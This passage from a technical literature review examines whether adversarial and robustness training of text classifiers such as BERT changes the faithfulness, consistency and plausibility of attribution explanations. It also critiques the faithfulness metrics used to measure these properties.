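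The last term, $L_{\text{guide}}$, pushes the model's attention towards integrated-gradients scores. During training, REGEX computes these scores for each token and makes a copy of the text with the lowest-scored tokens masked. It applies the term to both the original and the masked text. The whole procedure takes 2.1 times as long as ordinary training.

Li and colleagues tested BERT on six review datasets, using five attribution methods and a random ordering of words. One of the methods, DeepLift, compares each network unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. They inverted sufficiency so that higher is better, and rescaled both scores by the model's response to an empty text. Each cell shows the ordinary model's score, followed by the REGEX model's.

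| Dataset | Sufficiency: random order | Sufficiency: integrated gradients | Sufficiency: DeepLift | Comprehensiveness: random order | Comprehensiveness: integrated gradients | Comprehensiveness: DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38, 0.30 | 0.41, 0.49 | 0.42, 0.71 | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.43 | 0.25, 0.52 |
| IMDB | 0.32, 0.34 | 0.36, 0.53 | 0.36, 0.80 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.24, 0.32 | 0.25, 0.62 |
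| Yelp | 0.23, 0.35 | 0.25, 0.53 | 0.29, 0.82 | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.16, 0.23 | 0.16, 0.63 |
| Amazon digital music | 0.34, 0.50 | 0.39, 0.62 | 0.31, 0.66 | 0.13, 0.18 | 0.17, 0.24 | 0.10, 0.21 |
| Amazon pantry | 0.25, 0.55 | 0.27, 0.52 | 0.19, 0.82 | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.17 | 0.15, 0.52 |
| Amazon instruments | 0.16, 0.52 | 0.17, 0.58 | 0.21, 0.82 | 0.26, 0.16 | 0.29, 0.19 | 0.29, 0.56 |

REGEX improved sufficiency in all 30 combinations of dataset and attribution method in which training and test texts come from the same source. Comprehensiveness fell in seven of the 30, although Li and colleagues state in their abstract that REGEX improves the scores in all settings. It fell for attention scores on all three Amazon datasets, and for integrated gradients and a simpler method, gradient times input, on two each.

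On Amazon instruments, the sufficiency of a random ranking of words rose from 0.16 to 0.52 after adversarial training, almost as much as that of integrated gradients. A random ranking contains no information about the model, so a rise of this size must come from the model's greater tolerance of missing words. On pantry reviews, keeping randomly chosen words preserved the REGEX model's confidence slightly better than keeping the words that integrated gradients ranked highest.

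DeepLift's gains are harder to dismiss because the training target doesn't directly produce them. REGEX steers attention towards integrated gradients and doesn't use DeepLift in training. On pantry reviews, DeepLift's sufficiency went from slightly below the random order's to 0.27 above it. On SST, DeepLift's sufficiency rose by 0.29 while the random order's fell. DeepLift's comprehensiveness roughly doubled or more on all six datasets.

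Li and colleagues then removed parts of REGEX to find out which mattered. The complete method's scores match those for SST. I put the ordinary model's SST scores in the first row for comparison.

| Training | Sufficiency: scaled attention | Sufficiency: DeepLift | Comprehensiveness: scaled attention | Comprehensiveness: DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Attention guidance only | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
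| Robustness terms only | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Complete REGEX | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. The robustness terms alone account for 70 to 88 percent of the improvement, depending on the column. Attention guidance alone left sufficiency almost unchanged and lowered comprehensiveness. These results are the best evidence so far that training for robustness can raise faithfulness scores on text. They don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, though, because Li and colleagues removed virtual adversarial training and the gradient penalty together. The comparison also lacks a random-order baseline for the partly trained models.

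The REGEX results may differ from the small changes that Crothers and colleagues measured on film reviews because the two kinds of training differ. REGEX smooths the model's response to small shifts in every embedding, which training on a fixed set of rewritten reviews does not necessarily do.

### A check with a second classifier

Li and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on how the robust model reacts to missing words. For each model, they trained a new classifier on only the top-ranked words and measured how well it predicted the class. With DeepLift, the REGEX model's words gave a higher F1 than the ordinary model's on all six datasets, but only by 0.4 to 3.5 points. On IMDB, where the new classifier saw just 2 percent of each review, F1 rose from 87.2 to 87.6, while DeepLift's comprehensiveness rose from 0.25 to 0.62.

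The two results don't contradict each other. The second classifier tests whether the selected words are good evidence for the class, and a word can be good evidence without having influenced the first model. Still, if REGEX had made DeepLift select very different and much more informative words, the second classifier would probably have improved more. Much of the jump in comprehensiveness on IMDB probably occurs because the REGEX model depends more heavily on words that attribution had already found for the ordinary model.

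### Robustness and comprehensiveness without adversarial training

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* describes a RoBERTa classifier that learns to match its integrated gradients to external word scores, some of which come from a larger language model. The classifier never trains on attacked texts. On the bank customers' questions, accuracy under attack rose from 70.3 to 85.0 percent and comprehensiveness from 56.7 to 68.2 percent. Sufficiency, where lower is better here, improved from 35.9 to 24.0 percent.

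A classifier can become more robust, at least to the attacks in this experiment, while depending more on a few words. These attacks add keywords from a wrong class or swap the right keywords for wrong ones. When an attack only adds a misleading keyword, the right one stays in place, and a model can resist by relying on it more strongly, which also raises comprehensiveness. The same strategy would make the model more vulnerable to an attacker who deletes words. The results may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers used the method's own word scores to decide which classes the attacks should imitate.

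### The claim that adversarial training reduces fidelity

In the position paper *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) reviews how improving one desirable property of an AI system can damage another, and makes the opposite claim to Yoo and Qi's. He notes that adversarially trained image classifiers often learn features that people find easier to interpret. But in other kinds of data, he writes, robust features don't match human perception in the same way, and adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations.

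The sources cited for this claim offer little support for it in the case of text. For the reduced fidelity, Cresswell cites a 2025 engineering journal article by Zhou and colleagues. According to its title, the article studies adversarially trained convolutional networks, which are best known for classifying images, and the title doesn't mention text. For the mismatch between robust features and human perception, he cites one paper on attacks against reading-comprehension systems and another on attacks against speech recognition. Such attacks show that these systems make mistakes people would not make, but they don't show how well a robust model can be explained. Cresswell also acknowledges that he looked for negative interactions and set the positive ones aside.

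The measurements on text classifiers don't establish that adversarial training generally raises or lowers fidelity. No newer study seems to repeat the comparisons by Yoo and Qi or by Crothers et al. with several training runs per model, or to extend them to language models much larger than BERT. The later version of the paper by Crothers et al. adds evidence about starting weights, which strengthens the case for repeated runs but adds nothing to what was known in 2023 about the effect of adversarial training.

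## Whether robust models give different explanations

A faithfulness score depends partly on how the model reacts to missing words, so a change in the score after adversarial training doesn't show whether the explanations have changed. Several studies compare the attributions directly. Some measure consistency, which is how well the attributions of a text and its attacked version agree. Others measure explanation stability, using attacks that try to change the explanation without changing the predicted class. Others measure plausibility, usually as the overlap between the attributions and words people marked as evidence.

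Each of these can improve without any improvement in faithfulness. Suppose an ordinary classifier adds up one number per word, and the words of "a warm and funny film" contribute 0.1, 1.0, 0.2, 2.0 and 0.5 to the class "positive". An attacker replaces "funny" with "droll", which contributes 0. The ranking changes from "funny, warm, film, and, a" to "warm, film, and, a, droll". Kendall's rank correlation is the share of word pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. Six of the ten pairs keep their order, so the correlation is 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2. In a robust model where "droll" also contributes 2.0, the whole ranking stays the same and the correlation is 1. If the attributions list the true contributions, they are perfectly faithful for both models.

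A plausible explanation, like the attribution that returns the same scores for every text, can be completely independent of the model. For example, an explanation that highlighted words from a fixed list of praise and insults would look plausible on film reviews. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) similarly notes that a very stable attribution map for an image can still point to a misleading region.

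### Ordinary adversarial training and consistency

Chen and Ji (2022) argue in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* that a robust model should give a text and its attacked version the same label for the same reasons. In their illustration, a model correctly classifies both versions of a positive film review, but relies mainly on "clever" in the original and on "cinema" in the attacked version. The same model misclassifies a negative review when an attacker changes "dull" to "pesky". On this view, an inconsistent explanation is a sign that the model classified the attacked text correctly for a poor reason.

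Chen and Ji tested BERT, DeBERTa and two older kinds of network, an LSTM and a CNN. They used four datasets, SST-2, IMDB, AG News and TREC, the last of which is a set of questions sorted into six types. They attacked the models with TextFooler and PWWS. PWWS takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and also swaps names for similar names. For adversarial training, they attacked the current model, added the resulting texts to the training data, and repeated this three to five times.

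Chen and Ji then compared the integrated gradients of each test text with those of its attacked version, using Kendall's rank correlation and top-five overlap, the share of the five highest-scored words that the two attributions have in common. For the overlap, a synonym counts as the word it replaced. They compared the attributions for each class and averaged the results. This prevents a changed prediction from reversing the signs of the scores, which can happen in tests of adversarial sensitivity. The table gives their results for BERT under TextFooler. Each cell lists the values for the ordinary model, the adversarially trained model and a model trained with FLAT, their own method, in that order.

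| Dataset | Accuracy under attack (%) | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.72, 5.60, 12.41 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.44 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.64 |
| IMDB | 3.84, 23.28, 28.35 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.46 | 0.33, 0.25, 0.38 |
| AG News | 11.84, 30.67, 32.29 | 0.39, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.53 |
| TREC | 37.60, 40.00, 55.00 | 0.44, 0.52, 0.58 | 0.87, 0.89, 0.90 |

On AG News, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.84 to 30.67 percent while the rank correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.25. Ignoring ties, this means that about 63 percent of word pairs kept their order under attack, compared with about 70 percent for the ordinary model. The top-five overlap fell too. (Overlaps are comparable only within a dataset. TREC questions average ten words, so even two random choices of five would share about half.)

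Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in all 32 combinations of network, dataset and attack. The rank correlation rose in 14, fell in 12 and stayed the same in six. For the larger models, BERT and DeBERTa, it fell nine times and rose four times, whereas for the LSTM and CNN it fell three times and rose ten times. The split was almost the same with LIME, with eight falls and two rises for BERT and DeBERTa, and two falls and ten rises for the LSTM and CNN.

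The AG News result is less certain than the overall pattern. LIME's correlation for the same BERT models was 0.07 both before and after adversarial training, which is too low to fall much further and may largely reflect LIME's sampling noise. The adversarially trained BERT also lost 3.3 points of accuracy on clean news items. The LSTM trained on TREC under TextFooler, which had the second-largest fall in consistency, lost 3.2 points. These are the two largest losses of clean accuracy among the 32 adversarially trained models, and Chen and Ji ran each setting only once. Part of the apparent effect of adversarial training may therefore come from two poor training runs.

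The number of altered words could also affect the comparison. TextFooler stops as soon as the prediction changes, so it usually alters more words when it attacks a robust model. More altered words tend to lower the correlation, even if each one changes the explanation less. Chen and Ji don't report how many words changed or separate successful attacks from failed ones. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), a more recent study of explanation stability, includes a measure that counts changed explanations only where the predicted class stays the same. Such a measure would help here because it excludes successful attacks.

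### FLAT: equal importance for swapped words

FLAT, short for feature-level adversarial training, makes the model treat a word and its substitute as equally important. It learns a number $\phi_w$ between 0 and 1 for every word $w$ in the vocabulary. During training it masks words at random, keeping $w$ with probability $\phi_w$, and the classifier has to predict the class from what remains. The objective is

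$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; L_{\text{pred}} + \gamma \sum_{(x,x')}\;\sum_{i:\,x_i \neq x'_i} \bigl|\phi_{x_i} - \phi_{x'_i}\bigr|$$

where $x'$ is the attacked version of $x$. The term $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the classification loss on the masked texts, both original and attacked. It also contains a reward for unpredictable masks, with weight $\beta$, which keeps most words near 0.5 and lets only a few important ones approach 1. The second term penalises any difference in importance between a replaced word and its substitute. Once training is over, the model no longer masks anything but multiplies each word's embedding by $\phi_w$. If every $\phi_w$ were 1 and the penalty were absent, FLAT would be ordinary adversarial training.

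For BERT on AG News under TextFooler, FLAT had only slightly higher accuracy under attack than ordinary adversarial training (32.29 versus 30.67 percent), but a much higher rank correlation (0.45 versus 0.25). FLAT had the highest accuracy under attack and the highest correlation in all 32 combinations. The benefit partly carried over to attacks not used in training. On SST-2, BERT trained with FLAT against TextFooler kept 15.93 percent accuracy under PWWS, compared with 13.01 percent after ordinary adversarial training. Under Clare, which rewrites texts with a language model, it kept 5.29 percent, compared with 1.04 percent.

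Chen and Ji also tested an LSTM trained on SST-2 with FLAT's importance penalty, its reward for unpredictable masks, or both removed. Accuracy under attack was 17.76 percent with both terms, 9.99 percent without the penalty, 8.18 percent without the reward and 8.35 percent with neither. Without the reward, every $\phi_w$ stayed close to 1, so the penalty had almost nothing to equalise. Training with neither term should behave almost like ordinary adversarial training, which scored 12.36 percent in the main experiment. The four-point gap between these nearly identical procedures gives some idea of how much single runs can differ.

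FLAT improves consistency in much the same way as the robust model in the "droll" example. In a classifier that adds up word contributions, multiplying a word's embedding by $\phi_w$ also multiplies its contribution by $\phi_w$, so giving two synonyms equal values of $\phi_w$ brings their contributions closer together. The attributions then agree because the model itself has become more robust. But nothing in the objective makes an attribution describe the model more accurately, and Chen and Ji ran no removal test that could detect such an improvement.

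Consistent attributions are also desirable only when the substitute means the same as the original word. In one of Chen and Ji's examples, TextFooler changed "jacquot's tosca is a treat" to "jacquot's tosca is a cure". The adversarially trained LSTM still predicted "positive", but its most important word changed from "treat" to "is". The FLAT model's attributions stayed consistent, which Chen and Ji count in its favor. But "cure" is hardly praise for an opera film, so a model could reasonably ignore it.

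### DARE: stability in biomedical text

*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) targets the explanation, like the attacks described earlier, rather than the prediction, as in FLAT, and adapts the method to medical language. It uses the same measure as TransformerExplanationAttack, the largest ratio of change in the attribution to change in the text, written $r(s)$. A lower value means a more stable explanation.

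Like those attacks, DARE replaces words one at a time, but it ranks the words by how much the attribution changes when their embeddings shift slightly. The replacements come from a language model trained on suitable text. A separate model, trained to compare medical sentences, measures how much the text has changed. Because a medical text can have several correct classes, DARE requires the whole set of predicted classes to stay the same and adds up the attributions for all of them.

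Ivankay and colleagues applied DARE to patients' drug reviews, abstracts of cancer research and hospital discharge summaries, using a different BERT-type model for each. They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. One was adversarial training with A2T, again with replacements from the medical language models. The other was FAR, which they adapted from their earlier work on images and which trains on the objective

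$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Bigl((1-\delta)\,L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \delta\, d\bigl[A(x_{\text{adv}}), A(x)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $A$ is the integrated-gradients attribution, $d$ is the distance between two attributions and $\delta$ sets the balance. The search for $x_{\text{adv}}$ uses a similar mixture, so it looks for texts that raise the loss, change the attribution or both. The table shows the ratio $r$ and the cosine similarity between attributions before and after the DARE attack. The similarity is 1 when the two attributions point in the same direction.

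| Dataset and training | Integrated gradients: similarity | Integrated gradients: $r$ | DeepLift: similarity | DeepLift: $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts, ordinary | 0.06 | 2.2 | -0.09 | 2.6 |
| Cancer abstracts, adversarial | 0.46 | 1.3 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Cancer abstracts, FAR | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| Drug reviews, ordinary | 0.48 | 3.3 | 0.25 | 4.1 |
| Drug reviews, adversarial | 0.49 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 3.7 |
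| Drug reviews, FAR | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Discharge summaries, ordinary | 0.00 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 2.9 |
| Discharge summaries, adversarial | 0.00 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 |

Adversarial training lowered $r$ for all four attribution methods, including plain gradients and attention, on all three datasets. FAR lowered it further, to between 38 and 76 percent below the ordinary model's value. Ivankay and colleagues give no FAR results for the discharge summaries, which average 2,500 words.

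Some of the improvement from adversarial training comes from the denominator of $r$, the distance between the original and attacked texts. On discharge summaries, the integrated gradients changed as much as before (similarity 0.00 in both cases), and $r$ fell from 2.8 to 2.5 only because the distance rose from 0.18 to 0.20. The larger distance also accounts for nearly all of the fall for DeepLift, from 2.9 to 1.9. An explanation that takes a larger edit to disturb is more stable in a sense, but these attributions changed almost as much as those of the ordinary model. The gain on cancer abstracts is more substantial, because the similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.46 while the size of the edits stayed the same.

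FAR trains against changes in integrated gradients, so a large gain on that method is unsurprising. DeepLift's similarity on drug reviews also rose, from 0.25 to 0.77, though FAR never used DeepLift, which suggests that the model itself had become smoother. Other ways of training may not have such wide effects. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that the dynamics of ordinary gradient descent can make attributions more robust with almost no extra computation, but that the gain often doesn't extend to attention-based attributions. They trace this to softmax, the step that makes attention weights add up to 1. Attention did become more stable in the DARE experiments, which used different training.

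Ivankay and colleagues treat robustness as one aspect of a faithful explanation, but they report no removal test. FAR's penalty depends only on whether two attributions match each other, not on whether either matches what the model relies on. The substitutions also weaken the case for stability as a goal. In a review of an antidepressant, DARE changed "better or happier" to "better or anything", and the ordinary model's attributions changed so much that their similarity to the original attributions was -0.32. The patient's mood probably matters for the rating, so some change in the explanation would be appropriate.

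### Medical coding: plausibility and faithfulness side by side

In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same models, which assigned diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. Each code has its own attribution, which should point to the passage that justifies it. The researchers trained a RoBERTa-type model ten times with each method, making this one of the few studies that show how much results vary between runs.

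They tried three kinds of robustness training:

- Input gradient regularisation adds a penalty on steep gradients to the loss, as REGEX does.
- Projected gradient descent is adversarial training on shifted embeddings, with a limit on how far each number in the embedding may shift.
- Token masking starts from a trained model. It looks for a small set of tokens that preserve the model's output, masks the other 90 percent or so, and trains a copy of the model to give the same output with and without the masked tokens.

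For comparison, they trained a supervised model whose attention had to match evidence that human annotators marked. The table gives averages over ten runs on 61 test documents. F1 measures agreement with the marked evidence, in percent.

| Training | Attention: F1 | Attention: comprehensiveness | Attention: sufficiency | Gradient × input: F1 | Gradient × input: comprehensiveness | Gradient × input: sufficiency |
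|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 31.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Gradient regularisation | 37.7 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 33.0 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Projected gradient descent | 35.4 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 31.4 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Token masking | 37.0 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 33.1 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Supervised attention | 42.2 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 32.0 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

Gradient regularisation and token masking made the explanations slightly more plausible. For gradient × input, F1 rose by about 1.5 points, more than the variation between runs would easily explain, and by a similar amount on a larger set of 242 documents. Projected gradient descent, the only one of the three training methods that uses adversarial examples, lowered F1 for all five main attribution methods on the smaller set. On the larger set, it raised F1 for attention from 36.4 to 37.7 but lowered it for the three gradient-based methods.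 The evidence for the paper's general claim that adversarially robust models give more plausible explanations therefore comes mainly from the other two training methods.

The adversarial training shifted each number by at most 0.00001, so it may have been too mild to change much. Edin and colleagues don't report how well any of the models withstood attacks.

The faithfulness scores changed differently. Comprehensiveness changed by at most 0.03 for any method in the table. Sufficiency, where lower is better, improved by 0.02 to 0.06 with gradient regularisation and token masking. These scores cover only the 100 highest-ranked tokens and divide each drop by the original confidence, so they aren't comparable with scores from other studies. The comprehensiveness of a random ranking stayed between 0.02 and 0.04, so masking 100 random tokens hardly affected any of the models. REGEX, by contrast,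 sometimes sharply raised the scores of a random ranking.

Plausibility and faithfulness diverged most clearly under supervised training. It raised the F1 of attention, a measure of plausibility, by 5.6 points, far more than any robustness training did, but sufficiency, a measure of faithfulness, worsened from 0.29 to 0.42. The plausibility of gradient × input hardly changed. Edin and colleagues suspect that the supervision mainly corrected faults in attention as an explanation and did little to change the model's reasoning.

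One such fault is that attention often gives high scores to punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. These made up 32.2 percent of the tokens in the test documents but only 5.8 percent of those in the marked evidence. The model may use these tokens to store information about the surrounding words. How often attention gave them high scores varied greatly from run to run. Across ten runs of ordinary training, attention's comprehensiveness had a standard deviation of 0.08, which is larger than any effect of robustness training on comprehensiveness in this study.

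The choice of attribution method also mattered more than the training. Edin and colleagues introduced AttInGrad, which multiplies attention scores by gradient × input. For the ordinary model, it reached an F1 of 41.5 percent, about 10 points above gradient × input alone, and a comprehensiveness of 0.86.

F1 is an imperfect measure of plausibility here because the annotations are incomplete. If a summary mentions hypertension several times, annotators may have marked only the first mention, and an explanation that highlights a later one gets a lower score. F1 also depends on whether the model's prediction is correct. With ordinary training, attention reached an F1 of 39.6 percent on codes the model found and 27.7 percent on codes it missed. A faithful explanation of a missed code might well highlight passages the annotators didn't mark, since the model may not have used the evidence they did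 mark.

The study also partly tests the theory that robust models use fewer features. If they did, their attributions should be more concentrated, as Chalasani and colleagues found for images. Edin and colleagues measured the entropy of the attributions, which is lower when a few tokens have most of the total score. For gradient × input, it was 0.74 for the ordinary model, 0.74 with gradient regularisation and 0.73 with token masking. They call the result inconclusive because other changes in the scores could hide a reduction, but it does not support the theory for text.

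### Predicting the evidence along with the class

Some classifiers explain their own predictions by marking the words that support them. These words are called a rationale. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (2022), Li, Hu and colleagues present AT-BMC, which learns to predict the class and the rationale together from texts in which people have marked the evidence. Both predictions use the same BERT encoder, and the rationale extractor also receives the predicted class.

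AT-BMC uses two kinds of adversarial training, one on texts with altered names, places and numbers outside the rationale, and the other on shifted embeddings. The table shows the results when Li and colleagues removed these two kinds of training. In the MultiRC dataset, the model decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. Rationale F1 measures how much the model's rationale overlaps with the one people marked.

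| Training | Film reviews: accuracy (%) | Film reviews: rationale F1 (%) | MultiRC: accuracy (%) | MultiRC: rationale F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AT-BMC | 94.0 | 50.6 | 67.7 | 57.3 |
| Without altered texts | 93.5 | 48.0 | 66.6 | 55.5 |
| Without embedding shifts | 93.6 | 48.1 | 63.6 | 55.5 |
| Without either | 93.1 | 47.7 | 63.9 | 54.7 |

Adversarial training raised rationale F1 by 2.9 points on film reviews and 2.6 on MultiRC, averaged over three runs. Li and colleagues conclude that robust models lead to better rationales. But the altered texts used in training also came with human rationales. For film reviews, 1,198 altered texts were added to 1,200 original reviews with marked evidence, which almost doubled the extractor's training data. A control with ordinary paraphrases would show how much of the gain comes from the extra examples.

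AT-BMC was harder to attack than an ordinary BERT. On 100 reviews, its accuracy under TextFooler was 22 percent, compared with 1 percent for BERT, and its accuracy under PWWS was 38 percent, compared with 3 percent. The paper also reports that PWWS's success rate fell from 97 to 27 percent, but the 27 percent figure implies that AT-BMC classified only 52 of the 100 reviews correctly before the attack. That is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 94 percent, so accuracy under attack is the safer comparison. TextFooler changed an average of 24 percent of the words when attacking AT-BMC and 10 percent when attacking BERT, which supports the concern that tests of consistency use more heavily altered texts for robust models.

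Even a perfect F1 would not show that these rationales are faithful, because the classifier reads the whole text and need not use the words that the extractor marks. If changing a character's name switched the prediction from "positive" to "negative", the extractor could still match the human annotation each time by marking the same words of praise in both versions, but not the name.

### Retraining the explainer and leaving the model alone

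The experiments so far change the classifier, so we can't always tell whether the explanations got better or the model just became easier to explain. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) instead keeps the model fixed and trains the explainer against attacks. It uses sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds the model's internal state at one layer from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a readable label based on the texts that activate it, and people use the active features to interpret the model.

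Small changes to a text often changed these interpretations. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after averaged 0.37 across GPT-2's layers, on a scale where 1 means the two sets are identical. Replacing all the content words before the token they examined lowered the overlap to 0.18. In one example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activated features for workplace culture after a slight paraphrase, so someone using features to screen for dangerous requests would have let it pass.

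They then computed a guaranteed upper bound on the autoencoder's error. For each token, they used the embeddings of its synonyms to compute a continuous region of internal states around the attacked versions of the text. A verification program bounded the largest difference between any state in the region and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. This difference measures faithfulness because it compares the explainer with the model it stands in for. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 to keep this difference small lowered the verified bound by about 90 percent.

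But the features didn't become much more consistent. Of the 20 strongest features, there were only two or three that the program could prove would survive every change in the region. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 is partly responsible, because its prediction of the next token changed for 21 percent of the single-synonym paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful explanation has to change too. They also describe the opposite failure, in which an autoencoder always activates the same harmless features, so it is perfectly consistent but reveals nothing about the model.

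The study used GPT-2, which predicts the next token, rather than a text classifier, and the features describe the model's internal state instead of scoring the input words. A comparable experiment on a classifier would keep the model's weights fixed, train only the attribution method against attacked texts, and then check both consistency and faithfulness.

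## Tests of the faithfulness scores themselves

Most of the evidence on how adversarial training affects faithfulness comes from comprehensiveness, sufficiency and fidelity scores. All three can differ between two models even when the attributions describe both models equally well. To find out what else affects these scores, researchers have scored untrained models, traced the effects of masking inside a network, and built small models whose best possible scores they could calculate. They have also proposed replacement scores, but they designed most of these to compare attribution methods on a single model, which is easier than comparing an ordinary model with a robust one.

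### Random starting weights and untrained models

A BERT classifier consists of a pretrained encoder, which turns the text into numbers, and a small classification head, whose weights start out random. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained models that differed only in their random starting weights and compared their attributions. For each text, they took the quarter of the tokens with the highest attribution scores from each model and computed the Jaccard similarity between the models' sets, the number of tokens two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The models were nearly equivalent as classifiers but could still highlight different words.

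Li and colleagues repeated this test on REGEX, their robustness training method, with scaled attention as the attribution. Among four ordinary models, the similarity between pairs ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 and averaged 0.36, which means that two models shared a little over half of their top words. Among four REGEX models, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.56 and averaged 0.49, or about two thirds of the top words. Random choices would give a similarity of about 0.14. Robustness training therefore made the explanations more repeatable, though Li and colleagues still call the overlap low.

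Low overlap doesn't show that the attributions are unfaithful. Film reviews often contain several words that each reveal the verdict, and a model may rely more on "funny" than on "warm", or the reverse, by chance. Two models that rely on different words could be equally accurate, and faithful explanations of them would differ.

The test also compares word rankings, not faithfulness scores. Crothers and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite it as evidence that otherwise identical models can get dramatically different scores when trained from different initial weights. The medical-coding study gives more direct evidence, because the comprehensiveness scores of attention explanations varied considerably between runs of the same training.

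In a second experiment, Zafar and colleagues measured fidelity on models that had not been trained on the task. They kept the pretrained encoder and gave the head new random weights. Masking words in order of attribution still changed the models' predictions much faster than masking them at random.

The attributions may well be accurate, since integrated gradients can describe a random network as accurately as a trained one. A random head also probably doesn't separate the classes well, so many texts may lie near the decision boundary, where masking a few words can change the prediction. Either way, a model can have a fidelity score well above that of random masking without having learned the task, so higher fidelity after adversarial training is not an improvement in itself.

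*More Than Words* (2021) repeated both tests with whole sentences instead of tokens and found mixed results. In 10 of 12 cases with SHAP, the top sentences of trained and untrained models overlapped less than their top tokens did, which is the desired result. Across different starting weights, sentences were usually more consistent than tokens, except on the Wiki dataset, where tokens were more consistent.

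### Texts that never change class

Some texts, such as the film review "The beautiful images and solemn words", keep their predicted class however much of the text is masked. These texts can largely determine how models compare on fidelity. On Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa classify about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. But 86 percent of the comments kept their predicted class under any amount of masking with RoBERTa, compared with 9 percent with BERT. Fidelity was 11.8 percent for RoBERTa and 30.4 percent for BERT.

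Crothers and colleagues don't calculate fidelity separately for the texts that do change class, but we can get it by dividing each score by the share of those texts:

$$\text{BERT: } \frac{30.4}{0.91} \approx 33 \qquad\qquad \text{RoBERTa: } \frac{11.8}{0.14} \approx 84$$

This reverses the order of the two models. The same calculation gives values between 70 and 86 for seven of the study's eight classifiers, all except BERT on Wikipedia comments. The uncorrected scores range from 5.0 to 72.2. Most of the differences between these models therefore come from how many texts ever change class, rather than from how soon the change happens.

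The corrected figures don't rank the models fairly either, because they cover different texts. RoBERTa's 14 percent is about 28 comments, which may include many of the toxic ones, where masking the insult removes the reason for the prediction. BERT's 91 percent must be mostly harmless comments that the model classified as toxic only after heavy masking.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) points to a related bias: removing words is less likely to change a prediction if the model would also predict the same class for an empty text. If adversarial training changes the class that a model assigns to an empty text, fidelity can rise for one class and fall for the other, even if the word ranking stays the same.

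AOPC has no all-or-nothing penalty, but it depends on the model's confidence. Suppose removing a word lowers the logit, or log-odds, by 2. If the logit was 4, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88, a drop of 0.10. If it was 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, a drop of 0.46. A training method that only makes a model less confident can therefore raise its comprehensiveness score. Measuring the drop in log-odds avoids this problem. However, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) scored a small language model on both scales and found that the choice of scale could affect which attribution method scored best.

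### Masked texts outside the training data

Crothers and colleagues suspect that models react so differently to masking because heavily masked texts are unlike anything in their training data. To check this, they averaged each text's token representations from the encoder's second-to-last layer into a 768-dimensional vector. They then found the centre of each dataset in this space and tracked how the texts moved as they masked more tokens.

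The representations of the masked texts moved away from those of the originals in every dataset. They also became more alike, because the same token filled more and more of each text. With half of the average text length masked, the centre of the climate tweets' representations had moved by 0.46 for BERT and 0.34 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's representations of Wikipedia comments also moved less than BERT's, which may be why so few of its predictions changed.

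The problem also occurs with longer texts. The Wikipedia comments average 97 tokens, so masking two tokens has little effect. But the class usually changes only after much more masking, so fidelity still depends on texts that are far from the training data.

This drift doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) points out that when a given trained model's confidence falls after words are replaced, the replacement is undoubtedly the cause. How the model would have reacted if masked texts had been familiar is a question about a different model.

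Hase and colleagues object that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's reaction to unfamiliar texts depends heavily on the random seed and the training settings. They imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same text, a lone mask token, which the model has never seen with a label.

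Suppose such a model gives "funny" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask token 0.50, the comprehensiveness for "funny" is 0.45. If another seed leads to 0.90 for the mask token, the comprehensiveness is 0.05. A text of one word allows only one ranking, so the quality of the explanation can't account for the difference.

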